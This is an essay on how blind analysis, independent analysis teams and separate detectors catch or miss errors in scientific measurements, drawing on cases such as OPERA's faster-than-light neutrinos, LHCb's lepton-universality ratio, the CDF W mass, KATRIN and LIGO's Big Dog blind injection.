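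In the largest of these studies, from finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about market quality on shared data. Gao and Xiao (2026), who repeated the design with AI agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that the human teams' work took 27 person-years. The spread across the human teams' results was comparable to the statistical uncertainty that a single team would report.

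That finding gives a rough value for *r*. All the teams share the random scatter in the data, which is the common part of their error, while their different choices make up the private part. If the two parts are about equal, *r* is about 0.5, as in the example above, and an error bar that covers only the scatter is too small by a factor of about 1.4. The estimate is crude because teams that keep different records have somewhat different scatter. It also leaves out any mistake that all the teams made, which would raise *r*.

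### Were the teams answering the same question?

Critics of these studies reply that teams can differ because the organisers asked a vague question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that Breznau and colleagues tested several hypotheses at once. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from pensions to housing. Immigration might well affect attitudes to unemployment benefit but not to health care, so a team that reported both effects would add to the spread of results without making any debatable choice.

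Engzell also notes that much of the variation occurred within teams, and that an earlier published study of the same question reported 174 estimates with a similarly broad range. Most of the teams' results were close to zero, and the earlier study had also mostly failed to support the hypothesis, so he thinks the 73 teams may have replicated that study. He adds that survey data of this kind are poorly suited to a question about cause and effect.

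Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis or replicate the earlier work. This defence is reasonable, since social scientists often work with questions this loose. The criticism does weaken the 95% figure, which mixes variation within and between teams. But the choices and characteristics that the researchers recorded also failed to explain 82% of the variation between teams, and the teams still reached opposite conclusions.

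The red-card study also left some room for interpretation. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) points out that two analysts can disagree because one estimates an odds ratio and the other a difference in probability. That study fixed the target quantity in advance for its AI analysts, and they still disagreed widely. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) attributes part of the variability in many-analyst studies to three avoidable pitfalls. So some of the spread comes from flaws in the studies and some of it is real, but nobody has convincingly separated the two.

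The spread in these studies is probably larger than a physics collaboration would find. The Muon g-2 teams all estimated one precisely defined frequency, and when they compared results under a common offset, the corrections that followed were only a few parts per billion. They also had years to work and reviewers who examined every step, while a participant in a many-analyst study contributes one answer among dozens and has little at stake if it is wrong.

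If the organisers specify the data preparation, the target quantity and the statistical model, the teams' answers become comparable, but any mistake in the specification reaches every team. Some developers of N-version programs tried to avoid this by writing two independent specifications and checking them against each other before programming began. A collaboration could do the same by asking two groups to write down separately what they intend to measure.

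Each many-analyst study also covers only one question or a few related ones, and its organisers may have chosen a question because researchers disagree about it. The New York Times (2026) reports that members of the SCORE project, a broader effort, inspected hundreds of studies and reran many of them to learn what makes research hold up.

### Two detectors instead of two analyses

Adding more teams cannot remove an error that is already in the data. The clearest alternative is to build a second instrument. ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, sit at different points on the ring and record different collisions. Separate collaborations designed and built them with different magnets and sensors, and both collaborations found the Higgs boson in 2012.

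The formula shows how much separate data help. Suppose that random scatter in one dataset contributes a variance of 1 and each team's choices add another 1. One team with one dataset has a variance of 2. Averaging the results of four teams with the same dataset lowers it to 1.25, and even an unlimited number of teams could only approach 1. Two detectors with one team each give an average with a variance of 1, and two detectors with four teams each give 0.625. These figures assume that the two experiments have no errors in common, which is optimistic.

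| Source of error | Several teams, one dataset | One team at each of two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A coding mistake by one team | Causes a disagreement that the teams can trace to particular events | May cause a disagreement, but it could look like chance or a detector fault |
| A debatable cut or model | Adds to the spread among the teams | Noticeable only if its effect is larger than the random scatter |
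| A random fluctuation in the data | Affects every team | Unlikely to occur in both datasets |
| A wrong detector calibration | Affects every team that uses it | Noticeable if its effect is larger than the random scatter |
| A wrong theoretical calculation | Affects every team that uses it | Affects both detectors if both collaborations use it |

If several teams had analysed BICEP2's data with its faulty dust model, they would probably have agreed on the wrong answer. Planck's separate measurements exposed the error.

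Separate analyses of one dataset are much better at finding small mistakes than comparisons between experiments. Two teams using the same events inherit the same random scatter, which largely cancels when they compare results, so a difference far smaller than the statistical uncertainty can reveal a problem. The Muon g-2 teams found their small faults this way. Comparing Fermilab's result with Brookhaven's could never have revealed them, because Brookhaven's measurement was uncertain by 540 parts per billion. When two detectors disagree, physicists also have no shared events to check, and they may need years of further data to learn whether the cause was chance, the equipment or the analysis.

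Even ATLAS and CMS are not fully independent. They receive protons from the same accelerator, and their physicists rely on much of the same theory to predict what a signal and its background would look like. Both collaborations also knew of the 2011 hint at 125 GeV, and having a second detector could not have prevented either from tuning its cuts towards that hint.

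## Which errors does blinding catch, and which get past it?

Blinding keeps analysts from letting the result influence their choices, but it does not catch a loose cable or a wrong theory. The errors it misses are better documented than the ones it prevents, because someone eventually finds a fault like a loose cable, while an analyst who unconsciously steers a result leaves no record of it. The evidence that such steering happened in the past is indirect.

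### Measurements that followed earlier measurements

Since 1975, the Particle Data Group, an international team that compiles and averages measurements of particle properties, has occasionally published graphs of how its averages changed. Roodman calls some of these histories curious. The graphs are poor evidence of bias, though, because each average includes most of the measurements used in the previous one, so successive values would stay close together even if every experimenter worked perfectly.

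Klein and Roodman avoided this problem by going back to the individual measurements of the neutron's lifetime, the lifetime of a short-lived kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared each measurement with the average at the time and with the average accepted in 2004.

Unbiased measurements should scatter around the true value, so new measurements should on the whole have been closer to the modern average than to the earlier one, which was much further from the truth. Klein and Roodman found the opposite. They calculated chi-squared by dividing each measurement's distance from the comparison value by its quoted error, squaring the results and adding them up. If the error bars are right, the total should be close to the number of measurements, here 83. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern one.

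Both totals are well above 83, so the experimenters had also understated their errors. Klein and Roodman say that the effect is not striking and that they chose the four quantities themselves. They add that new measurements could agree with old ones without anybody wanting them to. Experimenters who use the same technique may all miss the same flaw in it, and a physical correction that nobody knew about for years would shift every early result the same way.

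Four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940 were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. The experimenters did not all use the same method, so a shared flaw in technique is a less convincing explanation here. Physicists often cite the episode as the classic case of expectation bias for this reason, but four results are too few to rule out coincidence.

### Results that agree too closely

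If experimenters stop when they reach the accepted value, their results should also agree with one another more closely than their error bars predict. Roodman gives the example of 14 measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of charged and neutral B mesons. Their chi-squared around their own average is 4.5, when about 13 would be typical (one less than the number of measurements, because the average comes from the same data). The measurements scatter only about 60% as much as expected, and chance alone would produce such close agreement 1.5% of the time.

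Caution could explain this as well as bias could. If every team had overstated its error by about 70%, the scatter would be as expected. Luck is also possible, since one or two in every hundred averages should look like this, and Roodman presumably picked the B mesons because they looked odd. He draws no conclusion against any single measurement. Klein and Roodman mention another suspiciously good agreement, a combined fit to solar neutrino data with a chi-squared of 70.2 where 81 is typical, but a value that low turns up by chance about one time in five.

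Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, looked for similar patterns in cosmology. They collected 637 measurements of 12 quantities from the abstracts of papers published between 1990 and 2010. They mainly used the 2011 results from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the oldest light in the universe, as the correct values. They calculated how many sigma each measurement was from the correct one.

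Before 2000 the average distance was close to 2 sigma, so cosmologists typically quoted error bars about half as wide as they should have been. Until about 1995, for instance, measurements of the expansion rate of the universe fell into two camps, one near 50 km/s/Mpc and one near 100. Each camp's error bars mostly excluded the other's values, and often the present value of about 70 too.

The measurements agreed more closely after the first WMAP results appeared in 2003. Croft and Dailey found 28 later measurements of the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Only 2 were more than 1 sigma from the value Croft and Dailey took as correct. With accurate error bars, about 9 would be expected that far away, and the chance of finding 2 or fewer would be about 1 in 450 if the measurements were independent.

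But the 28 measurements weren't independent. About 11 groups made them all, and Croft and Dailey point out that some probably shared data or used WMAP's results as a starting assumption, which would pull their answers towards WMAP's even if the researchers weren't biased. Cosmologists may also have overestimated their systematic errors out of caution. One of the 28 was 4 sigma away, so at least one group was willing to publish an odd value. Recent measurements of the expansion rate and of how clumped matter is had realistic error bars, so if cosmologists had a general habit of conforming, it didn't affect those two quantities.

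Croft and Dailey also compare their average distances with 1 sigma, but the average distance for a bell curve is 0.8 sigma, so averages slightly below 1 sigma for other quantities mean little. They treat the dark energy result as a warning and suggest that cosmologists do more blind analyses.

The Large Hadron Collider offers a larger sample, because physicists there have run hundreds of searches for supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. If the partners don't exist and the predicted backgrounds are sound, some counts should still be surprisingly high and others surprisingly low by chance. Nachman and Rudelius (2012), in *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches*, checked 137 signal regions from 14 papers and found too few surprising results, especially high ones. The overall pattern had a 1.8% probability of arising by chance. They thought the collaborations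 had most likely overestimated their uncertainties, but cautioned that they came up with this explanation after seeing the pattern.

In their follow-up on later data, *A Meta-analysis of the 8 TeV ATLAS and CMS SUSY Searches* (2014), Nachman and Rudelius got a different result. They found about as many surprising excesses as expected but too few surprising deficits, by 1.65 sigma for ATLAS and 2.77 sigma for CMS. They suggested that the uncertainties might not follow the assumed distributions, that the background estimates might be too low, or that new particles might be adding events.

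None of these is expectation bias, and the simplest form of expectation bias would produce the opposite pattern. In his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016), Nachman remarks that physicists tend to "worry less" about deficits than about excesses and therefore scrutinise them less. Analysts who looked for forgotten background only when they saw an excess would remove excesses and leave deficits alone, producing too many deficits instead of too few. Cautious error bars better explain the 2012 pattern, and blinding would not prevent them, because an analyst can overstate her uncertainties without knowing the answer.

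All of this evidence is weak, because every pattern has a harmless explanation that fits about as well. The argument for blinding depends less on proof that the bias distorted particular published results than on how easily the bias arises, as in the simulation where the imaginary student Igor tuned his cuts on noise.

### Blinding against a written plan

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) went further than these historical comparisons by running an experiment. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, they assigned some of 120 teams to blinding and others to preregistration. All the teams analysed the same new survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to find out whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether that depends on how normal and desirable people in their country consider religion to be.

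Of these teams, 61 preregistered their analysis, meaning they submitted a written plan before seeing the data. The other 59 developed their analysis on an altered version of the data and then submitted that analysis as their plan. In studies like this, a data manager might shuffle one column, so that analysts can see missing answers, odd values and the distribution of each variable but not the relationship they are meant to test. After submitting their plans, both groups received the real data and ran their analyses.

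Preregistered and blinded teams differed mainly in how closely they kept to their plans. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* estimates the probability that a team would depart from its plan at 38% with preregistration and 20% with blinding. Of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding people, 10 had preregistered, as had 8 of the 9 teams that changed how they measured religiosity. The published abstract reports a Bayes factor of 71 for fewer departures under blinding, which means the results were 71 times as probable if blinding reduces departures as if it doesn't. The earlier synopsis on Bayesian Spectacles gives a Bayes factor of 11, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

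Sarafoglou and colleagues had also expected blinding to save time, but both groups reported spending about the same time on the task, with strong evidence for no difference (a Bayes factor of 13). There was moderate evidence about whether teams found blinding less frustrating, and none either way about whether they found it less effortful.

The result on departures is useful but not surprising, because a blinded team can see problems in the data that a preregistering team has to guess at. If some respondents gave impossible ages, the blinded team would see them while planning and write a rule for them, whereas the preregistering team would discover them only after committing to its plan.

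The experiment can't show that blinding makes answers more accurate. Nobody knows the true strength of the link between religion and well-being, so there was nothing to check the answers against. Departures from a plan aren't necessarily mistakes, and a team that drops impossible ages has probably improved its analysis. Most importantly, neither group could see the real relationship before submitting a plan, so both had protection against tuning their choices to the answer. The experiment lacked a third group that analysed the data freely, which it needed to measure how much bias blinding removes.

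Bias would also have been hard to detect on the first question. Bayesian Spectacles reports that all 99 teams with comparable estimates found a positive link. Three of the remaining 21 teams reported evidence against one. The teams disagreed more on the second question. Of 101 comparable estimates, 97 were positive, but only 65% had an interval that excluded zero.

A better test of accuracy would use simulated data for which the organisers had set the true answer. They could tell every team to expect a wrong answer, hide the result from half the teams, and measure how far each half drifted towards it.

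### A loose cable under a blind analysis

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos travel faster than light. Its detector at Gran Sasso in Italy timed neutrinos sent through the Earth's crust from CERN, 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos have so little mass that theory predicts they travel within one part in 10^19 of the speed of light. According to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012), OPERA found them faster than light by 2.5 parts in 100,000, a 6-sigma result. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

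OPERA did its analysis blind. The analysts had to correct for delays in many cables and electronic parts to turn recorded times into a time of flight. They deliberately used out-of-date corrections from 2006, which left their working answer wrong by almost a microsecond, and put in the current values only at the end. Until then nobody knew the result, so nobody could have nudged it towards the speed of light or away from it.

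The mistake was in the equipment. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock underground. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) reports that the fibre was not connected properly, which delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. The master clock therefore ran late, and every neutrino's recorded arrival time was too early by the same amount. The collaboration had measured the fibre's delay before the fault appeared, so its correction did not include the extra 73 nanoseconds.

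The clock of the data acquisition system also had an error. This must have hidden part of the fault, because subtracting 73 nanoseconds from 60 would have left the neutrinos about 13 nanoseconds late. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports a corrected result in which they arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, so their speed is consistent with that of light.

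Repeating the measurement had not exposed the fault. Critics suspected that the long proton pulses CERN used to make the neutrinos had blurred the timing, so in late 2011 CERN sent very short pulses that let OPERA time each neutrino individually. The neutrinos still seemed early because the new test relied on the same fibre. Separate analysis teams would also have missed this shared error.

LVD, a neighbouring detector in the same underground laboratory, helped to locate the fault. Some cosmic-ray muons travelled almost horizontally through OPERA and then LVD, and the interval between the two detections should have stayed constant. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that it shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in mid-2008 and stayed there until the end of 2011, when the collaboration found and fixed the fibre. At nearly the same time, the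 ICARUS experiment, also at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos from CERN and found them moving at the speed of light. OPERA took new data in May 2012 with an improved timing system, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time, with a systematic uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds.

### False electrons at LHCb

The LHCb collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider made a subtler mistake in a blind analysis. It compared two rare decays of the B meson, one to a kaon and two muons and the other to a kaon and two electrons. The standard theory treats electrons and muons alike apart from their mass (lepton universality), so the ratio of muon decays to electron decays should be very close to 1. In 2021 LHCb reported 0.846, about 3.1 sigma too low, and theorists proposed new particles to explain the gap. The analysts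 had developed their procedure and completed their cross-checks before they looked at the ratio.

In December 2022 the collaboration replaced the result with 0.949. Its *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2022) reports this ratio and three similar ones, which all agree with the standard theory to within about 1 sigma. The change came mostly from hadrons, such as pions, that had been misidentified as electrons. These false electrons raised the electron count and so lowered the ratio.

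LHCb's *Test of lepton universality in b → sℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2022) attributes a rise of 0.064 in the ratio to stricter rules for identifying electrons and a further 0.038 to an estimate of the false electrons that remained. Together these account for 0.102 of the 0.103 difference. The new rules also selected partly different events, which might have moved the ratio a little by chance, but *b → sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (2023) puts the expected random change at only 0.033.

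Hiding the ratio couldn't help, because the analysts would have treated the false electrons the same way whatever the answer had been. Their main cross-check didn't help either, because it used a much more common decay, in which the B meson first produces a particle called the J/ψ. That decay yields so many true electrons that false ones hardly matter. The systematic uncertainty the analysts assigned while blind was also smaller than the error they later found.

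### The W boson's mass and the brightness of supernovae

Some blind results are disputed even though nobody has yet found an error in them. In 2022 the CDF collaboration, which ran a detector at a Fermilab collider that closed in 2011, published the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. CDF had hidden the mass with an offset until the analysis was final. Its result was 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (megaelectronvolts, a thousandth of a GeV), about 7 sigma above the standard theory's prediction of 80,357 ± 6. In 2024 CMS reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, in line with the theory.

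The CDF and CMS measurements differ by 73 MeV, more than 5 times their combined uncertainty of about 14 MeV. Both analyses were blind, yet at least one must have an error several times larger than its stated uncertainty. The CDF value is more likely to be wrong, because the CMS value agrees with the theory and with most other measurements, but physicists have not identified a mistake in the CDF analysis.

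A W boson decays too quickly for a detector to record it directly, and one of its decay products, a neutrino, escapes undetected. Analysts measure the momentum of the other product, an electron or a muon, and compare the spread of values with simulations for different W masses. A slight error in the momentum calibration, or in the model of how quarks move inside protons, makes the measured mass wrong. Blinding the result with a hidden offset does not reveal such an error, because the offset adds the same unknown number to a right value and a wrong one.

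Calibration also changed a blind result from the Dark Energy Survey. The survey measured exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae. These all reach nearly the same true brightness, so astronomers can judge their distance from how faint they look and trace how the universe has expanded. The team hid the cosmological results of its main analysis, published in 2024, until it had finished its tests. In 2025, cosmologists combined those results with other data and found 4.2-sigma evidence that dark energy changes over time, whereas the standard theory treats it as constant.

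Later in 2025 the supernova team recalibrated the brightness measurements, retrained its model of how supernovae brighten and fade, and corrected an approximation in its treatment of dust in the galaxies around them. The evidence for changing dark energy fell to 3.2 sigma. The sample contains about 1,600 distant supernovae from the survey's own telescope and about 200 nearby ones from other telescopes. A small mismatch between the telescopes would make all the distant supernovae look slightly too bright or too faint compared with the nearby ones, which would resemble a real change in dark energy.

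Hiding the cosmological answer kept the first analysts from choosing a calibration that favoured an exciting result, but it couldn't reveal the slight error in the calibration they took as an input. The remaining 3.2 sigma also depends on calibration, so further work could raise or lower it again.

### Errors that do not depend on the answer

Klein and Roodman write that blind analyses "solve one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations. To recognise that problem, one can imagine that the hidden answer had been different and ask whether the error would still be there. OPERA's fibre would have been loose whatever speed the neutrinos had. LHCb would have counted the same false electrons, and a wrong proton model would have misled CDF whatever the mass of the W. But Igor would have chosen other cuts if the noise had fallen differently, and Einstein and de Haas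 would have gone on checking their apparatus if their first value had been 2 instead of 1. Blinding prevents errors like Igor's because it removes the information that produces them.

Assumptions that everyone shares, such as one theoretical calculation of the background, get past blinding for the same reason as a faulty cable. Simple mistakes can also get past it. The Dark Energy Survey combined its data with results from the Planck satellite to test extended theories of cosmic expansion. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018) describes how the analysts shifted the axes of their plots by hidden amounts and did not look at the statistics that compare theories. They noticed only after unblinding that they had used the wrong Planck file for one of the theories. Using the right file hardly changed the final constraints, but it did change one of the statistics that compare theories.

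Blinding can, however, make faults in the apparatus easier to notice after unblinding. OPERA's analysts corrected for many separate delays that added up to roughly a microsecond. If they had seen the result as they worked and expected the speed of light, they might have kept revising those corrections, each for a defensible reason, until the 60-nanosecond discrepancy disappeared. The published speed would then have been right only because two errors cancelled, and the cable would have stayed loose. Because the analysis was blind, the discrepancy remained in the published result, and people then looked for its cause.

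They looked because the answer was astonishing. The LHCb, CDF and supernova results were also surprising, so physicists examined them closely. A calibration fault that happens to push a blind result towards the expected value doesn't prompt the same scrutiny. We therefore can't use these four cases to estimate how often blind analyses go wrong, because they exclude unsurprising mistakes such as the sign error in the earlier Muon g-2 analyses.

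## What do blinding and separate teams cost?

Blinding and separate teams take time and staff and leave researchers less freedom to explore, but nobody has measured the total burden for a large experiment. Measuring it would require a collaboration to do the same analysis twice, once blind and once open. In the religion study described above, blinded teams spent about as many hours as teams that wrote a plan, but those were small groups analyzing one survey. For large experiments, the evidence comes from individual cases.

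### Waiting for the answer

Klein and Roodman, who both favour blinding, write that in their examples it slowed the work only because analysts checked more carefully before unblinding. They give no durations. Symmetry reports that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and that some scientists spend time on fake data, which can feel like a waste.

The figure is clearer for LIGO, whose two detectors in Washington State and Louisiana search for gravitational waves. A wave reaches the two detectors within 10 milliseconds of each other. To learn how often noise alone would produce such a match, analysts shift one detector's record by a few seconds relative to the other, so any remaining matches are accidental. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, explains that a 5-sigma claim needs about ten million separate time slots. Slots much shorter than 0.1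 seconds would overlap, so collecting ten million takes about ten days.

A strictly blind analyst would not look at the real, unshifted matches during those ten days. LIGO looks at them immediately because the light from two merging neutron stars fades quickly, and astronomers want to point their telescopes within about 100 seconds. It sends out alerts, then tries to complete the statistical work as if it had not looked. Weinstein concedes that a purist would not call this a blind analysis.

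### Doing the same work several times

Muon g-2 had seven analysis teams but needed only two to produce an answer. The faults that the other five helped to expose were tiny compared with the final uncertainty, so on that evidence alone the extra teams achieved little, but nobody could have known this beforehand.

The 164 finance teams in Menkveld's study together spent 27 person-years, about two person-months per team. The four black hole imaging teams worked for seven weeks. A second team costs far more for a detector analysis that takes years, unless AI systems can do the extra work cheaply.

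Isolation also wastes effort. The rules kept the imaging teams from warning one another, so each had to work out for itself how far to trust the Mexican telescope. In Klein and Roodman's view, competition partly makes up for this because rival groups think more creatively and finish sooner.

A collaboration can need fewer staff if it duplicates only part of the analysis. KATRIN, an experiment in Karlsruhe that aims to measure the neutrino's mass, fits its data with two programs. One calculates the expected measurements directly from a physical model, and the other uses a neural network trained on about a million examples from the same model. Acharya, Aker and colleagues (2025) report excellent agreement between the two in *Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data*. The comparison can expose a mistake in the fitting, but not an error in the model that both programs use.

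### Faults that appear only at unblinding

KATRIN's blinding is designed to let analysts see as much as possible. When tritium decays, it emits an electron and a neutrino, which share the available energy. If the neutrino has mass, the fastest electrons have slightly less energy, so the experimenters study the upper end of the electrons' energy range. The molecule left behind also takes a variable amount of energy, which blurs the measurement. *Analysis methods for the first KATRIN neutrino-mass measurement* (2021) describes how the collaboration replaced part of the blur in its calculations with a blur of random width, so that analysts could fit real data but would get the wrong mass.

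The collaboration nevertheless found two faults only after unblinding its first five measurement campaigns, according to *Overview of Neutrino-Mass Determination* (2026). One was a disagreement between two ways of measuring the energy that electrons lose in the tritium gas. The other arose in the fourth campaign. KATRIN counts electrons at a series of voltage settings, and partway through that campaign the experimenters changed how long they spent at each one. The voltage also drifted slightly, so if most of the data for one setting came early and most of the data for the next came late, the two points were on slightly different energy scales. Combining all the runs then put a false bend in the curve.

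A hypothetical fourth type of neutrino would also produce a bend, and the collaboration's search for such a neutrino found a false signal at 99.98% confidence. The analysts had developed their methods largely on simulated data, which presumably did not include this combination of changes. They solved the problem by splitting the campaign in two.

The collaboration then stopped, and teams reviewed every systematic uncertainty before unblinding again. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Aker, Batzler and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes made after the first unblinding and the effect of each. Together, the changes moved the fitted squared mass from −0.05 to −0.14 square electronvolts, with an uncertainty of about 0.14. A real squared mass cannot be negative, but random scatter can push the fitted value below zero.

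### Correct the mistake or leave it?

If KATRIN had kept the first value, it would have published a number it knew to be faulty. But correcting it meant making decisions after seeing the answer, which blinding is meant to prevent. The second unblinding gave less protection than the first because everyone already knew roughly what to expect.

After unblinding, analysts tend to find the mistakes that made the answer surprising, because those are the ones they look for. Reviewing every uncertainty reduces this problem, because reviewers are then about as likely to find errors in either direction. KATRIN's analysts also had little reason to steer the result downwards, because their method gives the same upper limit on the mass for any negative result.

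LIGO had a harder case in 2003. It had tuned its search for short bursts of gravitational waves on about 10% of the data, and the expected background in the rest was less than 0.1 events, according to LIGO slides. When the analysts opened the data, they found one event. It appeared in both detectors then running at the Washington site and in the one in Louisiana. Microphones at the Washington site had recorded a low-flying propeller plane at that moment, whose pilot was lost, according to Weinstein. The plane's noise had entered both Washington detectors, and a small random fluctuation happened to occur in Louisiana at the same time. Private planes were not allowed over the site, so the analysts had made no rule for them.

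Everyone agreed that the event was a plane, but they disagreed about whether to count it. The simplest calculation gives a 90% upper limit of 2.3 bursts in the period searched if there were no events, and counting one event makes the limit 3.9, which is about 70% higher and so weaker. Weinstein describes a long "religious war" between statistical purists and people who thought it was too early for strict blinding, including the scientists who had built and operated the detectors. The published limit was 0.26 bursts a day over about ten days of data, or 2.6 in total, so the collaboration apparently did not count the plane.

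Klein and Roodman describe a similar puzzle in which nobody can identify the cause. Suppose analysts expect 2 background events in the signal region and find 7. Background alone would produce that many only about once in 220 experiments. But events from the new particle should cluster around one energy, and these are spread evenly across the region. The analysts can't easily claim a signal, but if they dismiss the events, they are using their expectations to discard an inconvenient result.

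Klein and Roodman allow the analysts to interpret such events as background without changing the cuts, but warn that after unblinding it is very difficult to judge how likely each event is to be signal. Some experiments avoid the problem by fixing beforehand a formula that weights each event by how much it resembles signal or background. Evenly spread events then get little weight, regardless of what the analysts would prefer.

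### The Big Dog

The LIGO collaboration and its counterpart at Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, once hid from hundreds of scientists whether an apparent discovery was real. About a year earlier, they had agreed to let a team of about five people secretly add simulated signals to the detectors. The team did this by nudging a mirror with a magnetic field. It could add several signals or none, and it recorded what it had done in data channels that the others promised not to read.

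On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal like the one expected from two merging black holes. Within about half an hour, scientists on a conference call decided to alert outside astronomers. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. According to LIGO's account, four robotic telescope projects and the Swift satellite took images of the sky, and the analysts estimated that noise would produce such an event only once in 7,000 years.

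The collaborations drafted a discovery paper, and a separate committee checked the evidence. On 14 March 2011, about 400 people met in California or by video and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient to announce a detection. The laboratory's director then opened an envelope and told them that the signal was fake.

The exercise had taken six months. In Nautilus, the LIGO scientists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall alternating between exhilaration and exhaustion, and having to get 700 scientists to agree on every word of the paper. Neither account gives the hours worked. If 100 people had spent half their time on the event, it would have taken 25 person-years, about as much as the 164-team finance study. The outside astronomers also used telescope time to look for a source that did not exist.

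The team that added the signal had made mistakes too. It had used software with an outdated model of the wave, so a simulated merger of a neutron star and a black hole looked like a merger of two black holes. A sign error in one detector made the signal seem to come from the wrong part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for these faults, they recovered the signal's correct properties.

The exercise tested the whole process, from the first alert to the wording of the announcement. Its main achievement was to make the collaborations agree on a standard of evidence before anyone's reputation depended on a real event. Kanner and Weinstein add that the possibility of a fake gave everyone a reason to doubt their first reaction, whether they thought the detectors were too weak or were eager for a discovery.

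The exercise did not test whether the collaborations would reject a false alarm, because the signal was designed to resemble a real one and voting to accept it was the right decision. A harder test would have been a fake detector fault that resembled a wave.

When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, the scientists reused the checklist and committee structure from 2010, but first they had to establish that nobody had planted the signal. They searched the channels that recorded planted signals and considered whether a disgruntled former colleague was responsible. If the wave had arrived a few days later, a secret team might have been active, and its members might not have been allowed to say whether they had planted it. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) reports that LIGO added no secret signals during its next observing run and had no plans to add any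 in future.

### Golub's objection

In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, the physicist Robert Golub (2023) argues that blinding has little place in physics. He takes most of his evidence from Klein and Roodman's own review, but their circumstantial evidence of bias does not convince him. In their graphs of past measurements, the values jumped when precision improved greatly, which suggests to him that physicists had adopted better techniques. He thinks blinding to avoid a problem that may not exist is overkill, especially when it makes systematic errors harder to find.

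Golub points to KTeV, which had to reveal its hidden sign early to study its systematic errors. He also cites the Irvine gravity group, which released its first blind value despite later improvements. In his view, the group published a result it knew to be wrong merely because the analysis was blind. He also argues that blinding has not removed analysts' preconceptions if they may dismiss events that do not look like the expected signal.

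He gives particular weight to a story that Klein and Roodman heard from the physicist Burton Richter. Richter's group was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had found that fewer than about one pion in a million decayed this way, so the group concentrated on reducing background. Then the group heard that an experiment at CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. Richter switched to the part of the data where the decay should appear and found the signal "right there", where he could have seen it on the first day.

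Golub prefers to rely on the experimenter's integrity. He recalls his mentor, Zacharias, saying that experimental physics is "really all about Character".

Klein and Roodman wrote long before Golub, but their review answers some of his points. They agree that the danger of missing something unexpected is serious, which is one reason they advise hiding as little as possible. KTeV in effect followed that advice when it dropped the hidden sign but kept the hidden offset. The Irvine group's readers could see the result both before and after the improvements, which is different from publishing a known error as the final answer.

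Richter's story also supports blinding, because it shows how expectations can mislead good physicists. Klein and Roodman do not say that his group was doing a formal blind analysis. Hiding the signal region would have kept the group from seeing the decay, but the group missed it because it believed an earlier limit that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred and looked in the wrong place.

The appeal to character is the weakest part of Golub's argument. Igor and the physicist who stops looking for bugs when the answer looks right may both be honest. Golub quotes Richard Feynman's account of physicists who measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan. They looked for errors when they got a value well above Millikan's and checked less carefully when it was close. Golub accepts that blinding would help in cases like this.

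An experiment that others can repeat within a few months may not need elaborate safeguards against bias. Aaron Roodman told Symmetry that blinding matters most when the stakes are high, and gave the example of a survey telescope that astronomers will build only once.

### Rules that lower the cost

Opening part of the data first is the best protection against missing something obvious. Suppose an experiment would record 3 events if a decay occurred one time in a million. At Richter's rate of one in ten thousand, it would record about 300, and a 10% sample would contain about 30. Klein and Roodman report that NOMAD, a neutrino experiment, openly analysed its first run, 20% of its data, and hid the signal region in the rest. For its first publication, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory developed its method on 70% of the data and kept 30% hidden to check for gross bias.

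Analysts can also study faults in data that cannot contain the answer, as LIGO does with its time-shifted matches. They look for noise that coincides with readings from seismometers, microphones and other sensors, and make rules to exclude those periods before looking at the real matches. They would have caught the plane this way only if they had thought of planes, or if one had flown over at another time during the run.

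Before unblinding, a collaboration can agree on which changes it will allow afterward. Klein and Roodman recommend deciding in advance what to do about a forgotten cut. A collaboration might also agree to fix every coding error, whichever way the fix moves the result, and to have someone who does not know the result judge whether a proposed change is justified. These rules cannot cover everything, but they make it harder to invent a rule that suits the result.

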